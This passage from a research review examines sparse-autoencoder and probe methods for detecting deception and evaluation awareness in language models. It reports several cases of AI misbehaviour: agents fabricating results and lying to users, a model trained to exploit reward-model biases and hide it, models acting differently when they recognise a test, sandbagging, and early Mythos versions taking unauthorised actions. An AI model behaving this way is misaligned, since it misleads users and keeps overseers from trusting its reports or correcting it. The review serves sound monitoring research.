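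The table gives AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on labelled examples of the same kind of lie. The probe uses the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Dense probe | SAE probe | Dense ceiling | SAE ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
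| Falsehoods about itself, told to convince a user | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE gave no clear gain but lost little. The ceilings suggest that its latents retain most of the information a probe could use. The problem is that a probe trained on one set of lies does not transfer to others. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the probe did worse than chance, tending to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

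This matters for tree penalties, which need a general parent latent above the specific kinds of deception. If the kinds share no common direction at this layer, a parent labelled "deception" would be the analyst's invention. In a related test, Moustafa and colleagues found that training on all three types of lie together never gave the best result. But they compared only two depths, so a common direction could exist at another layer.

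### Instructed and spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, September 2026) found better evidence of a shared component. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two kinds of scenario. In one, the prompt told the model to deceive or to be honest. The other only contained an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the answer was deceptive. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes, averaged over honest and deceptive answers.

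| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

The directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.519, and those for omission 0.435, compared with a chance level of 0.011. A latent could therefore represent something the two settings share. But probes trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly identified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. An analyst who collects examples by telling a model to lie may therefore miss much of its spontaneous deception.

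Luikham also steered the model away from deception in the spontaneous scenarios where it had fabricated an answer. The direction from instructed examples made 96.6% of these answers honest, and the direction from spontaneous examples made 86.2% honest. Random directions made 35% honest, so without this control a useless direction could have looked moderately effective. The percentages for the two deception directions match 28 and 25 successes out of 29, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

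Directions taken from the last token of the prompt steered the model most effectively, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that token was barely better than chance, at 0.530. Probes worked well only on the response tokens. So a latent that detects deception well may not control whether the model lies, and vice versa. The intervention test is essential for a latent that analysts want to use for control, but less so for one they want to use for monitoring.

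### Recognising a test

Anthropic has used SAE latents to study whether Claude models recognise tests. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests for misbehaviour, latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were more active in the final version. On one set of tests, they measured latent activity only on the prompts, so the increase there could not have come from the model's own remarks about a test.

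They then suppressed ten latents and four directions derived from pairs of prompts, one at a time, in 100 staged scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. Without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 made it mention a test less often, and suppressing some of them raised misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents with the same strength reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour.

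That is good evidence that some of these latents affect behaviour, although the highest figure is the best of 14 attempts and the team had tuned the strength to make effects visible. The effect also depended on the scenario. In tests about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero whatever the team suppressed.

In 1,000 unmodified responses from an earlier version of the model, the same latents predicted misbehaviour only weakly among the responses that did not mention a test. This may be because a latent labelled as representing fictional content can respond to signs of a test without representing the conclusion "this is a test". Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, but warned that this does not rule out strategic deception.

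Studies of open models have mostly used dense directions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, this direction separated benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. But benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

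At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The direction hardly predicted which responses would show it, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer, but a strong correlation would have been hard to find with so few positive cases. Steering activations towards the "evaluator" side made remarks about tests more common in three of the four steered models, though by very different amounts.

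*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar split across 35 models. Probes distinguished tests from deployment best around the middle of the network, with AUROC reaching 0.86. Yet adding the direction at a single layer barely changed behaviour in the three models where this was tested. The highest AUROC came from a Llama model with only one billion parameters, which suggests that the probe can succeed by detecting simple cues in the prompt.

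A newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes activations in words. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied NLAs to 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model believed it was in a test. More than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% were flagged as aware, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

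In a blackmail scenario, the NLA's descriptions expressed awareness less often than the model's output did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a statement of awareness did not express it. If the representation of awareness is that brief, penalties that favour lasting activations would weaken it by smoothing latents over neighbouring tokens. But the descriptions may also have left it out, because they are incomplete and often contain false details.

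Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, is the most interesting case of unprompted deception. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's tools found features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Early versions of the model took deceptive and unauthorised actions while pursuing users' tasks. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, describes an automated pipeline that used SAE latents for deception and evaluation awareness to monitor training transcripts.

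This shows that developers find such latents useful in practice, but examples of a latent firing during known misbehaviour do not reveal how often it misses other misbehaviour or fires on harmless cases. Peiris (2026) also points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the system card does not report its SAE latents and its separate emotion vectors together on the episodes most relevant to alignment, so readers cannot compare the two methods there. Newer models still commonly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic describes this recognition as significant and not always verbalised in Claude Mythos 5.

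### A concept the dictionary missed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report a rare case in which an SAE missed a safety-relevant concept that researchers knew the model had learned. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this.

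The team trained an SAE on general text that did not include these documents, then gave it to an AI agent that had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's success rate in any setup. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that agents could succeed with an SAE whose training data included the synthetic documents.

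The most likely cause is a lack of examples, which a structured penalty cannot supply. Linking the chocolate latent to others in a group or tree would not create a latent for reward-model bias if the SAE's training text almost never activated that concept. Adding relevant text, as Specialized SAEs do, addresses the problem more directly, but the auditor must already suspect the right subject.

Agents with an NLA found the root cause without access to the training data. The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because the team built it from copies of the audited model, which had been trained on the documents. The method worked only at some layers. An NLA trained deeper in the network described specific biases but not the general idea.

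Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future pre-release audits of Anthropic's models to check whether a model knows it is being tested without saying so. They have also published training code and trained NLAs for open models, so a structured SAE has to compete with this method as well as with ordinary SAEs and probes.

### False alarms when deception is rare

A detector can score well on a balanced test and still be impractical when deception is rare. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 477 everyday tasks that put them under pressure, for instance through a faulty tool or an instruction that conflicted with the user's. When one agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, it wrote its own "return label" file, sent that and told the user it had sent the printable label. Depending on the agent, between 0% and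 24.8% of the runs with a clear verdict were deceptive.

Among linear probes trained to detect deceptive reports, the one for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on real transcripts from Gemini agents. But if only one turn in 100,000 were deceptive in ordinary use, most of the turns it flagged could be false alarms, even if it performed as well as it did in the test.

| False-alarm rate per turn | Deceptive cases caught | False alarms in 100,000 turns | False alarms per true detection |
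|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 1,000 | about 5,300 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 2,000 | about 3,500 |
| 5% | 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Within this range, a stricter threshold does not help much, because it loses true cases about as fast as it removes false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about two per million turns to give one false alarm per true detection while catching 18.9% of cases. Confirming that rate would take roughly 1.6 million honest turns with no false alarms.

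The table is probably too optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues counted detections per transcript but false alarms per turn. Their transcripts averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest transcripts. If one transcript in 100,000 were deceptive, about 79,000 honest transcripts would be flagged for each deceptive one correctly flagged.

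The team replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than the agents' own. The results therefore show what a second model can detect from the text, but not what the Gemini agents represented when they wrote their reports.

If a tree's parent latent were active in every true case but on only one in 1,000 other turns, gating on it would cut unrelated false alarms from 5,300 per detection to about five. But many false alarms probably come from agents honestly reporting a failed task. The parent may be active on those turns too, in which case the gate would not remove them.

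### Testing structured penalties on these targets

None of these experiments compares dictionaries with and without a group, tree or graph penalty. Yeon and colleagues came closest, but they used graph-regularised SAEs to steer refusal rather than deception. The case for using structured penalties to find features for deception or situational awareness therefore rests on theory, synthetic data and results for more common features.

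The audited Haiku model could be used for a direct test. Researchers know which documents taught the model its hidden concept, so the concept can serve as a planted feature in a real network. They could mix those documents into an SAE's training text at rates of one token in $10^4$, $10^5$ and $10^6$, train matched dictionaries with and without the penalty at each rate, and find the lowest rate at which a latent for reward-model bias appears. The penalty would help with a real rare feature if it lowered this rate more than a wider dictionary or extra passes over the same text did.

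A latent that passed this test would still need checking on deception itself. Researchers could compare honest and deceptive answers to the same scenarios, keep whole types of scenario out of training, and measure false alarms on a large sample of ordinary conversations. They should choose the latent and its threshold before looking at the test data, because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will separate a few dozen lies from honest answers by chance.

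## Telling the model's structure from the analyst's

A structured dictionary could detect deception well but misrepresent how the network organises it. A penalty that rewards groups or trees tends to produce them whether or not the network has them. The hierarchical SAE that Muchane and colleagues built, for example, would contain a complete hierarchy even if the activations were random noise. Before training starts, analysts usually have ideas about how deception is organised, and they may treat a dictionary that matches those ideas as confirmation.

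### No dictionary is neutral

Supporters of structured penalties have a good reply: ordinary SAEs impose structure too. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, trace this structure to the encoder. An encoder first computes a score for each latent, $v = W^\top x + b$, and then moves the scores to the nearest point in a set $S$ of permitted codes:

$$z = \Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2.$$

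This is a projection onto $S$, a different operation from the weighted sum that produces each score. For a ReLU SAE, $S$ is the set of codes with no negative entries. For a TopK SAE, codes in $S$ also have at most $K$ nonzero entries. A JumpReLU SAE combines ReLU with a second projection, onto codes of zeros and ones, which determines whether each latent is on.

The choice of $S$ limits which activations can make a latent fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. If three concepts sit at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, any such latent that fires on the middle one also fires on a neighbour. A TopK latent fires only when its activation is among the $k$ largest, so the region where it fires can have a more flexible shape. But TopK assumes that concepts point at different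 angles and all have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data with known concepts. In the first experiment, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs detected an easily separable cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1), but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. The TopK SAE did rather poorly on both. In the second experiment, the five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE used the same number of latents for each, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better. Similar problems appeared in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech.

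The team also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which activates latents according to the activation's distance from learned points. It detected both clusters in the first experiment perfectly, and had the most selective latents for ten classes of photographs. However, SpaDE also assumes that concepts lie far enough apart, and it can split a concept into special cases if it is too sparse. All these experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a language model's activation usually combines many features. They show that an SAE's assumptions affect what it finds, but not which assumptions suit a language model.

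The reply shows that having a prior isn't enough to make structured penalties unacceptable, but some priors are still riskier than others. A tree with "deception" at the top builds in an assumption about deception that a flat boundary doesn't, and an error that matches the analyst's expectations is harder to notice.

The analyst's categories may also differ from the network's. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both a human concept and a latent as sets of inputs, and the two sets need not match. A latent that fires on tigers and cars seems to mix two concepts, but only because people have separate concepts for them. Similarly, a form of deception that the network represents as a single concept might have no name in any taxonomy.

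*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a reason to think that a network may have true features, rather than only more and less convenient descriptions. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, the true dictionary, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The paper proves that, under some further conditions, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ latents at once. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary is both as small and as sparse as the true one.

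Real activations may not meet these conditions, but Peng and colleagues tested predictions of the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. In hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and later returned. The dictionaries were trained without a tree penalty, so this is evidence that some hierarchy comes from the models. But the theory also predicts that dictionaries recover the most common features first, so a rare feature could be real and still be absent from every dictionary that is practical to train.

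### Why rarity gives the prior more influence

Suppose a prior is worth $n_0$ observations and the data contain $n$ examples. A standard Bayesian estimate of a proportion is then

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,(\text{prior guess}) + \frac{n}{n_0+n}\,(\text{observed proportion}).$$

A prior worth 100 observations contributes 83% of the weight in an estimate from 20 examples and 0.5% in an estimate from 20,000. A single sample of 20 million tokens would contain 20 examples of a feature that fires on one token in a million and 20,000 examples of a feature that fires on one in a thousand.

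For instance, an analyst might believe that a parent feature is present in 90% of the child's occurrences, when the observed share is 30%. The estimate would be 80% if the child is rare and 30.3% if it is common. The 80% estimate seems to support the analyst's belief, but it mostly reflects that belief, because a rare child provides little data to correct the prior.

The formula describes quantities that training estimates once for the whole dataset, such as a decoder column or the strength of a connection. The graph penalty on neurons had this effect on a rare feature's direction. The influence of group and tree penalties on the latents themselves doesn't fade as the dataset grows, but more data can still reveal a mistake in the assumed structure. If a child feature occurs without its supposed parent 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that 20 examples of the child will include no such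 case, while 200 examples would almost certainly include some.

### How much the analyst supplies

Fixing only a block's size imposes relatively little structure, because training can leave part of the block unused. Fel and colleagues gave one block 16 dimensions to represent the orientation of curves in InceptionV1, an older vision model. A circle needs only two dimensions, but the block also used patterns that repeat two and three times per full turn. Together with the circle, these patterns accounted for 89% of the block's variance, and nobody had specified them in advance. A fixed size can still mislead, since Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that merged up to three separate features.

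Groups of latents can also be learned during training, or an analyst can look for them after training an ordinary SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. On synthetic data, the resulting groups matched the planted ones. Looking for groups after training can't distort the dictionary, which already exists, but it also can't recover a feature that the dictionary missed. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues consider their method unreliable when latents respond to several things at once.

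A graph built from co-activation imposes more of the analyst's structure, because it fixes relations that may hold only in the text used to count co-activations. Outside labels impose even more, because they add categories that people chose.

#### Guided Group Featurizers

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, show what outside labels can do under favourable conditions. They used photographs in which people had outlined objects from 75 categories, such as baseball gloves and doughnuts, and trained block-sparse dictionaries on activations from DINOv3. GGF works in three steps:

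1. For each category, it finds the main directions in the activations of patches that the object covers, and uses them as one group's starting directions. Any other groups start at random.
2. It trains the whole dictionary on reconstruction alone, then picks the groups that best represent and detect each category. These need not be the groups it started with.
3. It continues training with two more losses. One rewards the chosen group for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings, and the other for responding more strongly on the object's patches.

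The labels made groups much easier to interpret. AI reviewers compared pairs of images that strongly activated the same group, using models with 75 groups. They found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs for GGF, 59.9% for the same architecture without labels (the Vanilla version), and 67.9% for a version that used the object losses but not the label-based start.

In the most relevant test, the team withheld about half the categories from guidance and then, for each category, selected the group that detected it best.

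| Dictionary | Share of image crops containing the object that one group detected |
|---|---|
| GGF, category included in guidance | 90.6% |
| GGF, category withheld | 66.1% |
| Object losses without the label-based start, category withheld | 59.2% |
| Vanilla, no labels | 57.2% |

All four had false-positive rates of about 5%. Guidance therefore added about 33 percentage points for categories on the list and 9 for those left off it. The 9-point gain suggests that labels can improve a dictionary's general organisation. However, the withheld objects still appeared in the training images, and the team used those objects' labels afterwards to choose groups and thresholds. GGF was barely better than the version without the label-based start at locating withheld objects within an image (22.9% against 22.2% average precision).

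Guidance also made reconstruction worse. With 4,096 groups, GGF explained 76.9% of the variance and Vanilla explained 80.4%. Extra training objectives normally reduce reconstruction quality somewhat, but the drop also means that the object categories were not the most efficient way to describe these activations. Agreement between GGF runs is weak evidence that the groups reflect the network's own structure, because the runs started from the same directions, which were derived from the labels.

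#### A taxonomy of deception

Object outlines are common and fairly uncontroversial, but a taxonomy of deception is neither, and it would impose the most structure of all these options. An analyst might place fabrication, omission and exaggeration under a parent category called "deception" but forget sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, which need not involve a false statement.

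The analyst could miss sandbagging, the unlisted form of deception, in several ways. If the tree reserves latents only for the three listed forms, sandbagging may not get one. If it does get a latent under "deception", a strict gate will silence that latent whenever the parent doesn't fire, and a parent that learned from the listed forms might often fail to fire on sandbagging. A listed latent may also fire instead. For example, if the sandbagging direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the omission latent's direction, the omission latent could fire at half strength, which would look to the analyst like mild omission.

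A test built from the same taxonomy wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose the dictionary detects 95% of listed deception and 5% of unlisted deception. Recall on the test would be 95%, but if half of all deception in deployment is unlisted, recall there would be 50%. Labelled deception latents have also failed during strategic lies, so the listed forms may be incomplete or wrongly labelled as well.

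A known taxonomy is still useful if the question is about the listed categories, as when a developer wants to monitor a fixed set of prohibited behaviours. Using one is also reasonable when the categories come from the model's training, like the documented biases in the audited version of Claude Haiku 3.5. In either case, the analyst can leave some latents ungated and outside the tree to catch other behaviours.

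The withheld-category test from GGF would also work here. An analyst could remove fabrication from the taxonomy, retrain, and measure how well the dictionary still detects it, then repeat this for each of the other listed forms. A large drop in detection would warn that the dictionary may also miss forms nobody listed. A small drop would be only partly reassuring, since the test covers only forms that somebody had already thought of.

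### Checks on the source of the structure

Several checks can help to separate the network's structure from the analyst's, though none is decisive alone.

| Check | Result that points to the network | Result that points to the prior, the text or the method |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled groups or rewired graph of equal size | The original recovers the feature better | Both do equally well |
| Deliberately wrong tree | Detection of the feature gets worse | The wrong tree looks just as convincing |
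| Agreement across seeds | The same relations recur from independent starts | A wrong tree produces as much agreement |
| Held-out description length | The structure saves bits on new text | It saves nothing or adds bits |
| Untrained network | The structure disappears | Similar structure appears |
| Causal intervention | Behaviour changes as the structure predicts | Matched unrelated changes have the same effect |
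| Dictionary trained without the prior | It contains the same feature | Inconclusive for a rare feature if it is absent |

To rewire a graph over neurons, the analyst picks two edges, a–b and c–d, replaces them with a–d and c–b, and repeats this many times. Every neuron keeps the same number of neighbours, but the pairs become arbitrary. If steering works equally well with the rewired graph, the benefit came from smoothing in general. For groups and trees, shuffling is informative only if the latents already have fixed meanings, as in the planted-feature experiment proposed earlier.

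A deliberately wrong tree might put "deceiving an overseer" under "weather reports". If language models still write convincing explanations for this pair, those explanations are no evidence for any tree. Cao and colleagues have shown that unrelated latents can pass a co-activation test. The analyst has to measure the damage from a wrong tree on text that contains the rare feature, because a feature that fires on one token in a million hardly changes the average loss.

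Description length has the same problem when averaged over all tokens, but an analyst can calculate it for a single connection. With 16,384 latents, naming a child's parent takes 14 bits. If the child fires on one token in a million overall, but on one in a hundred where the parent is active, knowing that the parent is active saves about 13.3 bits each time the child fires. By the second occurrence, a correct connection has saved more bits than it took to name the parent. If the parent is wrong, and the code assigns the child a hundredth of its overall probability when that parent is inactive, each occurrence without the parent adds 6.6 bits.

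This calculation requires identifying the child feature independently, such as with a linear probe. In a gated dictionary, the child latent never fires without its parent, so its activations would appear to confirm any tree the analyst chose.

### Agreement between training runs

Ordinary SAEs often learn different features when only the random seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The share depends heavily on the settings. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that about 64% of latents recurred in all three runs with 64 active latents per token, but only about 3% did with 256.

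A latent that doesn't recur across training runs may still reflect structure in the model's activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and counted how often each latent's direction reappeared. The latents that almost never reappeared still lay in a similar subspace from run to run, though their directions within it differed. When checking a group penalty, an analyst should therefore compare whole subspaces as well as individual directions.

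In the same study, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Lim and colleagues found that firing rate alone predicted stability weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.87 for six statistics together. Neither result establishes how stable very rare features are, because even 0.18% is 1,800 times as common as one in a million, and Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired on fewer than about 76 tokens per million.

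For a rare feature, finding a matching latent in another run tells us more than failing to find one. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a real feature, a latent that finds it in one run will have no match in either of two others 64% of the time. A false match is much less likely. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its latents but destroys their correspondence with another dictionary, no latent reached the similarity they required for a match. This control is a good template for testing structured dictionaries because it removes the relation being tested and keeps the rest of the geometry.

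A prior can also create agreement between runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small weight penalty raised the share of live latents common to different runs from under 2% to about 35%. But in one setting it also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The penalty removes weakly used latents, which could well include those for rare features. Runs that share a tree may agree simply because the analyst gave them all the same connections, so the useful baseline is the agreement among runs that share a wrong tree.

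### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether SAE latents reflect what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, written explanations of the latents predicted their activations about equally well for both. When the researchers gave the network a fresh random vector for every token, the explanations did little better than chance. Much of the apparent interpretability therefore came from regularities in the text.

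In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as latents for abstract concepts would, while latents in random networks mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how latents before a step of the network's computation influence latents after it, and finds that each latent depends on fewer others in trained networks than in random ones.

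For a tree penalty, the equivalent test is to train the same dictionary on a randomised copy of the network and count the parent-child pairs that meet the same criteria. If the copy yields as many pairs as the trained network, the tree probably reflects which words occur together, or the architecture of the SAE. A tree that appears only in the trained network is better evidence of the model's own structure, though it could still be one of several that fit equally well.

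*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the dictionary instead. It compares SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with versions whose decoder columns stayed at their random starting values (frozen) or had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values (soft-frozen).

| Measure, BatchTopK unless noted | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
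| Accuracy of written explanations | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The soft-frozen version did almost as well as the trained one, but its directions aren't entirely random. A column can turn by 37 degrees and still meet the limit, which is enough to give it a substantial component in any useful direction. The fully frozen version did clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing. The comparison shows that good scores on these measures don't require accurate directions, so a structured dictionary should beat both baselines before anyone treats its scores as evidence.

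The same study also ran a synthetic test with much rarer features than SynthSAEBench's, planting 3,200 features with firing rates from about three in a million to 6%. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of them, and TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A Matryoshka SAE, the only design with a built-in hierarchy, found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. It did not recover the rarest features, but these had no parents in the data, so the hierarchy had little chance to help.

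### Interventions and dictionaries without the prior

An analyst can test a tree's predictions about behaviour. If the network treats deceiving an overseer as a kind of deception, removing the general deception direction should affect every kind, while removing the specific direction should mainly affect the deception of overseers. The analyst has to change the network's own activations, because setting the parent latent to zero inside a gated dictionary turns off the child by design, whatever the network does. The control should be an equally large change along the direction of another parent with a similar firing rate, because near-random dictionaries can also score well on causal editing.

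The last check is to look for the same feature in a dictionary trained without the structured penalty. Finding it there is good evidence that the penalty did not create it. A rare feature may be absent only because the dictionary is too small, so its absence is weak evidence that the penalty created it. The frequency threshold from the Claude 3 Sonnet study implies that a feature occurring on one token in a million would need a dictionary with about a million live latents.

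If a dictionary that wide needs too much compute, the analyst can instead use labelled examples from new documents to compare the structured latent with the corresponding latents from wrong trees.
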